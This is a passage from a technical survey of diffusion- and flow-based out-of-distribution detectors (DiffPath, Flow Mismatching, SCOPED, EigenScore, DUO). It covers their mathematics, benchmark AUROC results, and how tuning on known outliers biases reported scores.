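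The outliers were seven protein families absent from the diffusion model's training data and a standard benchmark set that partly resembled that data. AUROC ranged from 0.639 for transporter proteins to 0.963 for HIV proteases, and the benchmark set scored 0.708. The paper also ran five standard anomaly detectors on the internal features of a network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds, and kept the best of them for each set. The path detector did better on six of the eight sets, but on the transporter proteins the binding network's features scored 0.919 against the path detector's 0.639. The path detector had an advantage because it was trained with examples of outliers, while the five standard detectors were trained only on familiar complexes. According to the paper, the familiar complexes used in the test came from the training data, which may have made them look more familiar than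 new ones would.

The most striking result is for carbonic anhydrases, the simple complexes whose likelihoods made them look familiar. The combined detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.951. This may be partly due to the examples of outliers used in training rather than the path features. These complexes had higher likelihoods than the training data, and a detector trained on examples of outliers can learn that unusually high likelihoods can indicate an outlier. The log likelihood ranked as the most informative of the 19 features, but several path features came close.

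### Velocities in flow-matching models

Flow matching trains a generative model on straight lines between noise and images. It draws Gaussian noise $x_0$ and a training image $y$, forms the intermediate point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+ty$, and trains a network to predict the velocity $y-x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Time now runs from noise to image. Many lines pass near each point, so the network learns their average velocity, and the paths it produces are usually curved even though the training lines are straight.

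An ideal flow-matching model follows the same probability-flow path as an ideal diffusion model once $x_t$ is divided by $t$, which gives the image plus noise with standard deviation $(1-t)/t$. The two kinds of model differ only in how they scale $x_t$ and parameterize time. Speed and path curvature depend on both, so the same image can have different values in each.

Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, use velocities to find defects in manufactured products. They train the model on flawless products. To test an image, they connect it to ten random noise images with straight lines instead of solving the path equation. At ten points along each line, they compare the network's velocity with the line's, pixel by pixel. For each pixel and time $t$, they keep the smallest squared difference among the ten lines, so a pixel gets a high value only if the difference is large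 on all of them. They weight these values by $t^2$ and average them over time to get a map of the image. The novelty score is the highest value in the map plus the average of its top 1%.

This method measures a difference between vectors, which is what the KL theorem calls for and the speed does not provide. Let $p$ be the distribution of flawless images and $q$ the distribution of test images, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be their noised versions. Chen and colleagues prove that the average weighted mismatch of an ideal network is

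$$t^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_p(x_t,t)-(y-x_0)\rVert^2=B_q(t)+(1-t)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_t}\lVert\nabla\log q_t(x)-\nabla\log p_t(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term, $B_q(t)$, is the error that would remain even if the network were trained on the test distribution. The second term is zero when $q=p$ and positive when the two noised distributions differ.

The weighted mismatch on the left-hand side equals the squared error of the noise prediction, because $x_t-t\,v_p(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise. So before taking the minimum over lines, the method computes the same denoising errors as the separate terms of the likelihood bound. It also has the same weakness on simple images, as the earlier Gaussian example with noise variance 0.0025 shows.

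| Test images | Remaining error $B_q$ | Score difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers (variance 0.01) | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| Smooth outliers (variance 0.001) | 0.286 | 0.370 | 0.656 |
| Rough outliers (variance 0.1) | 0.976 | 1.264 | 2.240 |

The smooth outliers have clearly different scores from the inliers, but they are so easy to denoise that their total is lower. Defects such as scratches and stains often add detail, which makes them easier to detect. A defect that replaces texture with a plain surface could be harder to find.

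For defect detection, Chen and colleagues report an image-level AUROC of 0.987 on MVTec-AD, which has 15 categories of objects and textures, and 0.980 on VisA, which has 12 categories of products. They also adapted other flow-matching detectors to the same kind of network and tested them on MVTec-AD. A detector that reconstructs the image and measures the change scored 0.966. WT-Flow, which runs the flow from image to noise to estimate density, scored 0.917 on pixels and 0.952 on features from a pretrained network. TCCM, which checks a single velocity against the contraction expected of normal data, scored only 0.639, but it was designed for tables rather than images. Chen and colleagues' full method needs 100 network evaluations per image. With two lines and two times, it needs four and processes about 86 images per second, but is less accurate.

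*Flownomaly* (2026) uses one velocity evaluation to predict what a normal version of the image would look like. It then uses the difference between this prediction and the actual image to locate defects and to score the whole image. Like Flow Mismatching, it does not follow a path.

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) argues that ordinary flow-matching models are too smooth for DiffPath's statistics to work. The paper considers models that generate an output from a given condition, such as a weather forecast from current measurements, and the task is to detect unfamiliar conditions. If the network's velocity changes only slowly with the condition, a slightly unfamiliar condition must produce almost the same path as a familiar one. This argument relies on the smoothness of trained networks and applies to conditions close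 to familiar ones. It does not show that flow matching removes path information in general, since an ideal flow-matching model follows the same path as a diffusion model.

Their solution is to train the difference into the model. During training, they alter familiar conditions slightly in the directions that most increase the network's error. Two extra penalties then push the velocity for each altered condition away from the straight-line velocity, one by its distance and the other by its direction. To test a condition, they generate an output and measure how far the path strays from the straight line between its ends, travelled at constant speed. They also prove that a path cannot depart from constant velocity without accelerating:

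$$\int_0^1\Bigl\lVert\frac{dv}{dt}\Bigr\rVert^2dt\;\ge\;\pi^2\int_0^1\bigl\lVert v-(\hat x_1-x_0)\bigr\rVert^2dt ,$$

where $\hat x_1$ is the generated output. They call the left-hand side the path's total curvature, but, as with DiffPath's second statistic, a change of speed along a straight line is enough to make it positive.

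## Second derivatives of the log density

The score is the slope of the log density, and its derivatives describe how that slope changes from point to point. These derivatives form the Hessian $H=\nabla^2\log p_t(x)$, a matrix with a row and a column for every pixel value. The Hessian describes density curvature at one point and one noise level.

DiffPath's path curvature contains only part of it. In DDIM's rescaled coordinates, an ideal network predicts the noise $\epsilon=-\gamma\,\nabla\log p_\gamma(\bar x)$, and the prediction changes along the path at the rate

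$$\frac{d\epsilon}{d\gamma}=-\gamma H\epsilon+\frac{\partial\epsilon}{\partial\gamma}.$$

Here the Hessian multiplies a single vector, the image's current velocity, and the last term adds the effect of the changing noise level. SCOPED and EigenScore instead measure the Hessian's trace or eigenvalues at a fixed point and noise level.

In the Gaussian example, second derivatives of the log density cannot distinguish inliers from outliers. Along a direction with variance $v$, at noise variance $\sigma^2$, the second derivative is $-1/(v+\sigma^2)$ at every point, so the Hessian is the same for an inlier, a smooth outlier and a rough one. Path curvature, however, grows with the image's value along the direction. Second derivatives can help only because real images are not Gaussian. If the inliers form several clusters, for instance, the log density curves differently inside a cluster than in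 the gap between two.

### SCOPED's ratio

Barkley and colleagues divide the squared length of the score by the trace of the negative Hessian:

$$T(x)=\frac{\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2}{\kappa(x)},\qquad \kappa(x)=-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x).$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over the distribution $p$. To see this, write $\Delta p$ for the sum of the second derivatives of $p$ itself. The quotient rule gives

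$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\Delta p}{p}-\frac{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}{p^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2-\kappa=\frac{\Delta p}{p}.$$

Taking the expectation under $p$ multiplies the right-hand side by $p$ and integrates it, which leaves the integral of $\Delta p$. This integral is zero for a smooth density that decays to zero in all directions, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa$, a classical identity for the Fisher information.

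For a Gaussian with variance $v$ in each of $d$ directions, the score is $-x/v$ and $\kappa=d/v$, so

$$T(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d\,v}.$$

In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio for a random sample has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.026. The ratio is 0 at the origin, where the density is highest. A ratio near 1 therefore indicates the thin shell where samples fall, and Barkley and colleagues propose the ratio as a measure of typicality.

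Unlike the ordinary typicality test, the ratio $T$ can still work when inliers have very different log densities. Suppose half the inliers come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and half from one with variance 4, in 3,072 dimensions. Their log densities differ by about 2,100, so both kinds of inlier have log densities about 1,060 from the average, and a test based on the average would flag them all. But near each shell one of the two Gaussians accounts for almost all the density, so $T$ is close to 1 for both kinds.

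### Why the identity can fail at a point

The identity holds only on average. At $x$, the squared score minus $\kappa$ is $\Delta p/p$, which is positive in some places and negative in others and averages to zero. Adding a little more Gaussian noise changes the density at each point in proportion to $\Delta p$. So where $\kappa$ is positive, $T$ is above 1 if more noise would raise the density at $x$, as it does far from the data, and below 1 if more noise would lower it, as it does at a peak.

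For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the ratio is $T=x^2/v$, and fewer than 5% of samples have a ratio within 10% of 1. In high dimensions the ratio settles near 1 because many independent directions contribute to it and their deviations cancel. Pixels in real images are strongly dependent, so how closely their ratios cluster around 1 has to be measured. A ratio near 1 also doesn't prove that an input is familiar, since the vector with its whole length in one coordinate, which passed the ordinary typicality test, has a ratio of 1.

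The ratio can even be meaningless between clusters. Take two equal one-dimensional clusters with unit variance, centred on 3 and −3. At the midpoint the density has a local minimum, the score is zero and $\kappa=-8$. About 0.59 units to either side, $\kappa$ is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, but found that $\kappa$ was always large in practice. This is plausible for noised images, where each of the many fine directions adds about $1/\sigma^2$ to $\kappa$.

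For Gaussian data, $\kappa$ is constant and the ratio ranks images exactly as the score norm does. The denoising error combines the same two ingredients in another way. With unshrunk images, it equals

$$e_t(x_0)=d+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\bigl[\lVert\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\rVert^2-2\kappa(x_t)\bigr],$$

so SCOPED takes a ratio where the likelihood bound takes a difference.

### Two noise levels and a random probe

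Computing the trace exactly would take one derivative calculation for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Hutchinson's estimator replaces them with a random vector $u$ whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since $u_iu_j$ averages to 1 when $i=j$ and to 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u^{\mathsf T}Hu\bigr]=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[u_iu_j]=\operatorname{tr}H.$$

Automatic differentiation computes $Hu$ without forming $H$, using about as much computation as one more network evaluation. Barkley and colleagues say that one probe is often enough. The error depends on how the probe's components are drawn. For the isotropic Gaussian, a single probe with Gaussian components has a relative error of about 2.6%, as large as the natural spread of $T$ among inliers. A probe made of random signs has no error in that case, because every $u_i^2$ is exactly 1.

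To test an image, SCOPED adds random noise at timesteps 1 and 300 and computes $T$ at each. A kernel density estimate fitted to inliers at the same timestep turns each ratio into a negative log density, and the larger of the two is the novelty score. Step 1 preserves the finest detail, while step 300 suppresses some of it but retains about 95% of the signal, as a share of total energy on CIFAR-10. Barkley and colleagues call step 300 mid-level, but the network has 4,000 timesteps, so both measurements come from the first tenth of the schedule.

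They also multiply $T$ by the sign of the sum of the score's components, reasoning that squaring the score discards its sign while the trace keeps it. But the sign of the score is not arbitrary, since the score always points towards higher log density. The factor instead adds new information about whether the model favours a brighter or a darker version of the image, because the sum is the rate at which the log density rises when every pixel gets brighter by the same amount.

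### SCOPED's image results

For every inlier set, Barkley and colleagues used the CelebA model released with DiffPath. The table compares the six-dimensional version of DiffPath to SCOPED, both with and without the sign factor.

| Inliers against outliers | SCOPED | SCOPED without sign factor | DiffPath-6D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
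| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.939 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.953 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.998 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.994 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.918 |

SCOPED comes within three points of DiffPath's average using two network evaluations and two derivative calculations, while DiffPath uses ten network evaluations. SCOPED's measurements can also run in parallel, whereas DDIM steps must run in sequence. A version that uses only step 300 averages 0.884. Both versions score lower than SCOPED would with the best timestep for each task.

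The typicality argument applies only to the tasks in this table with faces as inliers. The model learned the density of CelebA, so the identity gives a reason to expect ratios near 1 only for faces. When the inliers are CIFAR-10 or SVHN images, the kernel density estimate simply models how $T$ is distributed over them. Even when faces are the inliers, the plain ratio barely separates them from CIFAR images. The sign factor accounts for most of the success there, but it lowers AUROC in all three tasks with SVHN as the inlier set.

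Robot-control data fit the theory better. Barkley and colleagues trained one diffusion model on data from a simulated humanoid walking and another on data from a simulated humanoid standing. For both models, the ratios separated the two tasks perfectly. They concentrated near 1 on data from the task the model was trained on, and were higher and more spread out on data from the other task.

### The posterior covariance

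EigenScore uses the same Hessian to measure uncertainty through the posterior covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]$. This covariance describes how much the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image vary around their mean, which is the denoiser's output.

The denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, reveals this spread. With unshrunk images, the probability of a clean image $x_0$ given $x_t$ is proportional to

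$$p(x_0)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-x_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

Moving $x_t$ by a small vector $\delta$ multiplies the weight of each $x_0$ by a factor proportional to $e^{x_0\cdot\delta/\sigma_t^2}$. The average $D(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$ therefore shifts towards the candidates that lie in the direction of $\delta$, and it shifts further the more the candidates vary in that direction. Differentiating gives $\nabla D=\operatorname{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]/\sigma_t^2$. Combined with Tweedie's formula, this becomes

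$$\operatorname{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]=\sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t)=\sigma_t^2\bigl(I+\sigma_t^2H\bigr).$$

Statisticians call this Miyasawa's identity. When two clean images are plausible, a small change to the input can shift their relative probabilities and so change the denoiser's output a lot. The output stays the same if only one clean image is plausible.

Shoushtari and colleagues add up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along its top three principal directions. For Gaussian data, each eigenvalue is $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, so the largest belong to the coarse directions. SCOPED's $\kappa$ instead emphasises fine directions, because it is a sum of terms $1/(v+\sigma^2)$, which are largest for those directions.

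### Finding the leading eigenvalues

Shoushtari and colleagues estimate the eigenvalues by subspace iteration, which needs only ordinary runs of the denoiser:

1. Start with three random directions.
2. Move the noisy image a small distance $c$ forwards and backwards along each direction $u$, and run the denoiser on both. The difference between the outputs, divided by $2c$, approximates $\nabla D\,u$.
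3. Make the three resulting vectors perpendicular and of unit length, so that they do not all collapse onto the same direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each pass enlarges the components with large eigenvalues relative to the rest, so the vectors turn towards the leading directions.
5. Multiply the length of each final $\nabla D\,u$ by $\sigma_t^2$ to obtain its eigenvalue.

The method repeats this for 20 noise draws at each timestep. It then standardises the sums and adds them over timesteps to get the novelty score. In a later comparison, the method took about 7,000 network evaluations and 9.5 seconds per image on one graphics card.

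Shoushtari and colleagues explain why later timesteps add little with a lemma that is wrong for data with finite variance. They claim that all the eigenvalues approach $\sigma_t^2$ as the noise grows, so uniform noise hides the informative ones. In the Gaussian example, however, $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$ approaches $v$, not $\sigma^2$. In their proof, they show that $H$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sigma_t^2$ and conclude that $\sigma_t^2H$ vanishes, but it approaches $-I$.

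Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, give the correct limit for mixtures of Gaussians: under heavy noise, the posterior covariance becomes the covariance of the inliers as a whole. The practical advice still holds, but for a different reason: the noisy image no longer carries any information about the clean one, so every input gets the same eigenvalues.

### EigenScore's benchmark

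Shoushtari and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each inlier set and tested 500 inliers and 500 outliers per task. Their main results use timesteps chosen for each task on a validation set that includes outliers. The table also gives their results with the same five timesteps, from 100 to 300, in every task. The detector DDPM-OOD adds many levels of noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it.

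| Inliers against outliers | EigenScore, tuned timesteps | EigenScore, fixed timesteps | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.944 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.642 | 0.885 |
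| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.870 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.887 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.919 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.941 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.328 |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.817 | 0.784 |

EigenScore has the highest average, leading DDPM-OOD by five points with tuned timesteps and by less than two with fixed ones. Shoushtari and colleagues report a gain of up to 2% in the abstract of the conference version, compared with 5% in the earlier version. The method does best when SVHN is the inlier set and the outliers are more varied than the inliers. It is much weaker when the inliers are more varied, and DDPM-OOD beats it in all three tasks with SVHN as the outlier set.

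### Do outliers always get larger eigenvalues?

Shoushtari and colleagues claim more than a good average. They argue that outliers have systematically larger posterior covariances than inliers, which would justify a one-sided rule. Their argument starts from a proposition about denoising errors. Let $p$ be the inlier distribution and $q$ the outlier distribution, with ideal denoisers $D_p$ and $D_q$, and let $M_q(D_p)$ be the mean squared error of the inlier denoiser on outliers. The proposition expresses a KL divergence as an accumulated excess of denoising error. It implies that

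$$M_q(D_p)\ge M_q(D_q),$$

so the inlier denoiser does worse on outliers than the outliers' own denoiser would. A detector needs a different inequality, $M_q(D_p)>M_p(D_p)$: the inlier denoiser must do worse on outliers than on inliers.

The difference between these statements is clear when every outlier is the same blank image. The outliers' own denoiser always returns that image and makes no error, while the inlier denoiser makes some error, as the proposition requires. In the Gaussian example with inlier variance 0.01 and noise variance 0.0025, the inlier denoiser's squared error along a fine direction is 0.64 times the noise variance on the blank image and averages 0.80 times the noise variance on inliers. The blank image therefore looks more familiar than the inliers do on average.

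Javid and colleagues supply the missing term. With unshrunk images, their result is

$$M_q(D_p)-M_p(D_p)=\bigl[M_q(D_q)-M_p(D_p)\bigr]+\sigma_t^4\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\lVert\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the excess error from the proposition and is never negative. The bracket compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and is negative when the outliers are easier. Chen and colleagues found the same split for velocity mismatches.

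Javid and colleagues also measured both terms, using trained networks in place of ideal denoisers. The outliers were house numbers from SVHN, and the inliers were images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that the excess error offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage.

Another gap in the argument is that posterior variance equals the average squared error only when the inputs come from the distribution that the denoiser learned. On outliers, the error can be large even when the posterior variance is small. In the Gaussian example, a rough outlier has nearly three times the error of an inlier but the same posterior covariance.

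With other data, the posterior covariance can even be smaller for an unfamiliar input than for an inlier. Suppose that the inlier images contain plain patches, with variance 0.0001, and textured patches, with variance 0.01, and that the patches are large enough for the two kinds to be told apart through noise of variance 0.0025. The posterior variance along each direction is then about 0.0001 in a plain patch and 0.002 in a textured one. Almost any inlier has a textured patch somewhere, so the largest eigenvalue of its posterior covariance is about 0.002. A blank image has only plain patches, so its largest eigenvalue is about 20 times smaller.

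Some of the paper's evidence makes the wrong comparison for a detector, which compares different images under one model. One illustration, like the proposition, compares two models on the same images. It denoises photographs of faces with a model trained on faces and with another trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model gives blurrier outputs and larger eigenvalues.

The sum of eigenvalues has an advantage over score norms. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Shoushtari and colleagues found that the sum was higher for outliers than for inliers, while DiffPath's speed and path curvature were lower, so a rule that flags high values of either would fail. With fixed timesteps, the eigenvalues rank outliers above inliers in 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception is CIFAR-100 against CelebA, at 0.448. The tuned version avoids this reversal by using much noisier timesteps, which a user without outliers to tune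 on would have no reason to choose.

The proposition does not explain that advantage either. It concerns denoising error, so if it were the explanation, denoising error should work at least as well as the eigenvalues. But with the same timesteps and noise draws, denoising error averaged 0.652 over the twelve tasks, against 0.834 for the eigenvalues.

### When doubt works and error does not

Javid and colleagues give a case in which the order of the eigenvalues is guaranteed. The inliers lie on two parallel sheets, and the outliers lie on the plane halfway between them. Under heavy noise, an image could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser returns a point near the middle, which is correct for an outlier but wrong for every inlier. Because of this ambiguity, the posterior covariance has a large variance in the direction from one sheet to the other.

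With the sheets at 1 and −1, the averages in that direction are as follows.

| Noise standard deviation | Squared error, inliers | Squared error, outliers | Posterior variance, inliers | Posterior variance, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

At the higher noise level, the outliers have higher variances, as they should, but lower errors. Javid and colleagues prove that the total posterior variance is higher for the outliers at every noise level. The same holds for the sum of the leading eigenvalues, as long as the variance between the sheets is large enough to be among them.

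This may partly explain why EigenScore works, but only if the outliers fall between groups of inliers. It does not cover a blank image that resembles the plainest inliers. Javid and colleagues acknowledge that the order depends on assumptions about both distributions.

### DUO's two readouts

Javid and colleagues used this analysis to build DUO, a detector that combines denoising error with a measure of sensitivity. It uses a frozen diffusion model trained on the inlier set. To calculate the denoising error, DUO takes the squared difference between the clean image and its denoised version at each of several timesteps, standardises it at each timestep, and adds up the results.

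DUO computes its sensitivity readout from the activations of one intermediate layer, in the half of the network that rebuilds the image. DUO shifts the noised image slightly forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and records how the activations respond. It arranges the responses in a matrix $R$ with one row per direction and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^{\mathsf T}$. The sum is large when small changes to the input cause large changes in the layer. DUO selects the layer and three timesteps using only inliers.

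DUO then standardises both readouts on held-out inliers and combines them:

$$S=\gamma\,z_{\text{reconstruction}}+(1-\gamma)\,z_{\text{sensitivity}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is now a fixed weight between 0 and 1. It ranges from 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 model to 0.51 for the CelebA model. Among inliers, the two readouts have a slight negative correlation, so adding them cancels some of the ordinary variation between familiar images.

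The sensitivity readout is not strictly density curvature, because Miyasawa's identity connects the log density to the denoiser's output, and no such identity holds for an intermediate layer. Javid and colleagues use the two-sheet example to justify choosing an intermediate layer. In that example, later layers can hide or even reverse a signal that an earlier layer contains. They acknowledge that this analysis cannot show which features a trained network computes.

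Their measurements do favour the intermediate layers. Sensitivity at the best layers was higher for SVHN outliers than for inliers, while at the output the difference was close to zero or negative. The output result is further evidence against a universal order, but it may not carry over exactly to EigenScore, because 32 random directions cover only about 1% of the 3,072-dimensional space, whereas subspace iteration searches for the leading directions.

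### DUO's image results

| Inliers against outliers | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
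| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The reconstruction column shows the expected failure on simple outliers. Both CIFAR models restore SVHN's house numbers so easily that the AUROC falls below 0.15. Sensitivity corrects this failure, and reconstruction in turn adds between 9.6 and 13.4 points when SVHN is the inlier set. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, however, adding the misleading reconstruction readout to sensitivity lowers the score by six points. CIFAR-100 against CelebA remains difficult, as it was for EigenScore, and sensitivity does no better than chance there.

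In the same comparison, EigenScore averaged 0.838 and SCOPED 0.756. On the nine tasks Barkley and colleagues used, SCOPED averaged 0.80, below the 0.892 they reported, so its results depend considerably on the model or the implementation. DUO needs 197 network evaluations per image, but they can run in parallel, so it takes 0.28 seconds per image, about as long as DiffPath.

DUO's lead was larger on bigger images. With 256 by 256 pixel photographs of human faces as the inliers, DUO reached 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. The best competitor, *GEPC* (2026), averaged 0.826. It checks whether a diffusion model's predictions change consistently when an image is flipped, rotated or shifted. With ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels as the inliers, DUO reached 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against Textures, for an average of 0.882, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore.

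EigenScore still outperformed DUO on photographs of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, it scored 0.977 on LSUN and 0.974 on iSUN, against 0.952 and 0.955 for DUO. On Textures, DUO did better, scoring 0.947 against 0.756 for EigenScore.

### DUO on robot trajectories

Javid and colleagues also tried DUO on short stretches of movement by three simulated robots. They used published, unmodified diffusion models that plan movements. Each model was trained on recordings of one skill level, and recordings from the other levels were the outliers. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained controller, and "medium-replay" recordings contain everything that controller did while it was learning.

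| Robot | Inliers | Random movement | Medium | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 0.999 | – | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 0.997 | 0.513 | – | 0.999 |
| Hopper | Medium | 1.000 | – | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.579 | – | 0.998 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 1.000 | – | 0.940 | 0.993 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.516 | – | 0.882 |

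DUO detected random movement almost perfectly and expert movement nearly as well. It failed to detect medium recordings when the inliers were medium-replay, with all three results close to chance, mainly because the replay recordings already include movements much like those of the medium controller. When the medium recordings were the inliers instead, DUO detected the replay recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.869, as these contain clumsy early attempts that are absent from the medium recordings.

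## Choosing noise levels and thresholds without seeing outliers

Turning a statistic into a decision requires choosing which timesteps to measure, which second-stage model to fit, whether to flag unusual values on one side or both, and where to put the threshold. Anyone building a detector for real use must make these choices without knowing what the outliers will look like. But researchers working on a benchmark have the outliers at hand, and any setting they pick by comparing AUROCs uses information about those outliers.

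### Accuracy and cost on twelve tasks

Heng and colleagues compared several diffusion-based detectors on twelve tasks, with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serving as the inlier set against four outlier sets. DiffPath used its CelebA model for all twelve.

| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | Score norms at ten noise levels | 0.945 | 10 |
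| DiffPath-6D | Speed and path curvature | 0.931 | 10 |
| LMD | Error after masking parts of the image and filling them in | 0.865 | 10,000 |
| DDPM-OOD | Error after adding noise and restoring the image | 0.746 | 350 |
| Likelihood bound | Weighted denoising error | 0.689 | 1,000 |

The two methods that need the least compute have the highest averages. LMD uses a thousand times as many evaluations as MSMA and averages eight points lower. Scores vary widely between tasks, though. LMD is the best of the five on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.992, but close to chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, at 0.557.

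The number of evaluations is only a rough guide to running time. One DiffPath step takes nearly four times as long at 64 by 64 pixels as at 32 by 32. The count also excludes training, which MSMA needs for every new inlier set, and any search for good settings.

### What the direction of a rule gives away

Reversing a one-sided rule turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. A researcher who picks the better direction for each task after seeing the outliers will therefore never report an AUROC below 0.5.

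The likelihood bound has an AUROC below 0.5 on only two of its twelve tasks: CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.091) and CelebA against SVHN (0.105). Reversing the decision rule for those two tasks would raise its average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.823, well above DDPM-OOD's. This would not change the model and would require only knowing, for each task, whether to reverse the rule.

A two-sided rule prevents this leak, but it needs a second-stage model, and which model works best depends on the task. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests three such models on the same six statistics, which resemble DiffPath's.

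| Second-stage model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.841 | 0.916 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.886 | 0.910 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three when the inliers come from CIFAR-10 and the worst when they come from SVHN. Choosing the best method for each task would give an average about two points higher than the Gaussian mixture's. Some of these choices can be made using only inliers. For example, Mahmood and colleagues chose the number of mixture components by cross-validation. But this selects the model that best fits the inliers, which may not be the one that best detects outliers.

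### What SCOPED loses by not knowing the outliers

Barkley and colleagues measured how much knowing the outliers helps in choosing timesteps. With its standard timesteps, 1 and 300, SCOPED averages 0.892 over nine tasks. An "oracle" version, which uses the best of ten single timesteps for each task, averages 0.944.

| Timestep | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average of nine tasks |
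|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.799 |
| 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 | 0.850 |
| 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 | 0.884 |
| Best for each task | 0.964 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.944 |

Timestep 200 works very well when the outliers are house numbers but does far worse than chance when they are faces. Timestep 300 is within two points of the best choice when the inliers come from SVHN or CelebA. Over 90% of the gap between timestep 300 and the oracle comes from two pairs, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

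The oracle is an upper bound, as Barkley and colleagues call it, only for detectors that use a single timestep from those ten. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the standard version with two timesteps reaches 0.940, higher than the oracle's 0.885.

In their table, tuning the timestep on some outliers and applying it to others gives a lower average score than using timestep 300 for every task. If each task uses the timestep with the best average on the other eight, eight tasks get timestep 300, but CIFAR-10 against CelebA gets timestep 200 and scores 0.280. This lowers the average over the nine tasks from 0.884 to 0.818. The sample is small, since the nine tasks are built from four image sets.

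SCOPED's standard timesteps come from a rule that uses only inliers. The rule picks a point where signal makes up about 95% of an image's total energy, with noise making up the rest, and where the signal's share begins a roughly linear decline. This share falls smoothly, and the theory gives no reason to choose 95% in particular. Timestep 300 also had the best average of the ten that Barkley and colleagues tested. That may be due to the rule or to luck, and only tests on new datasets could show which.

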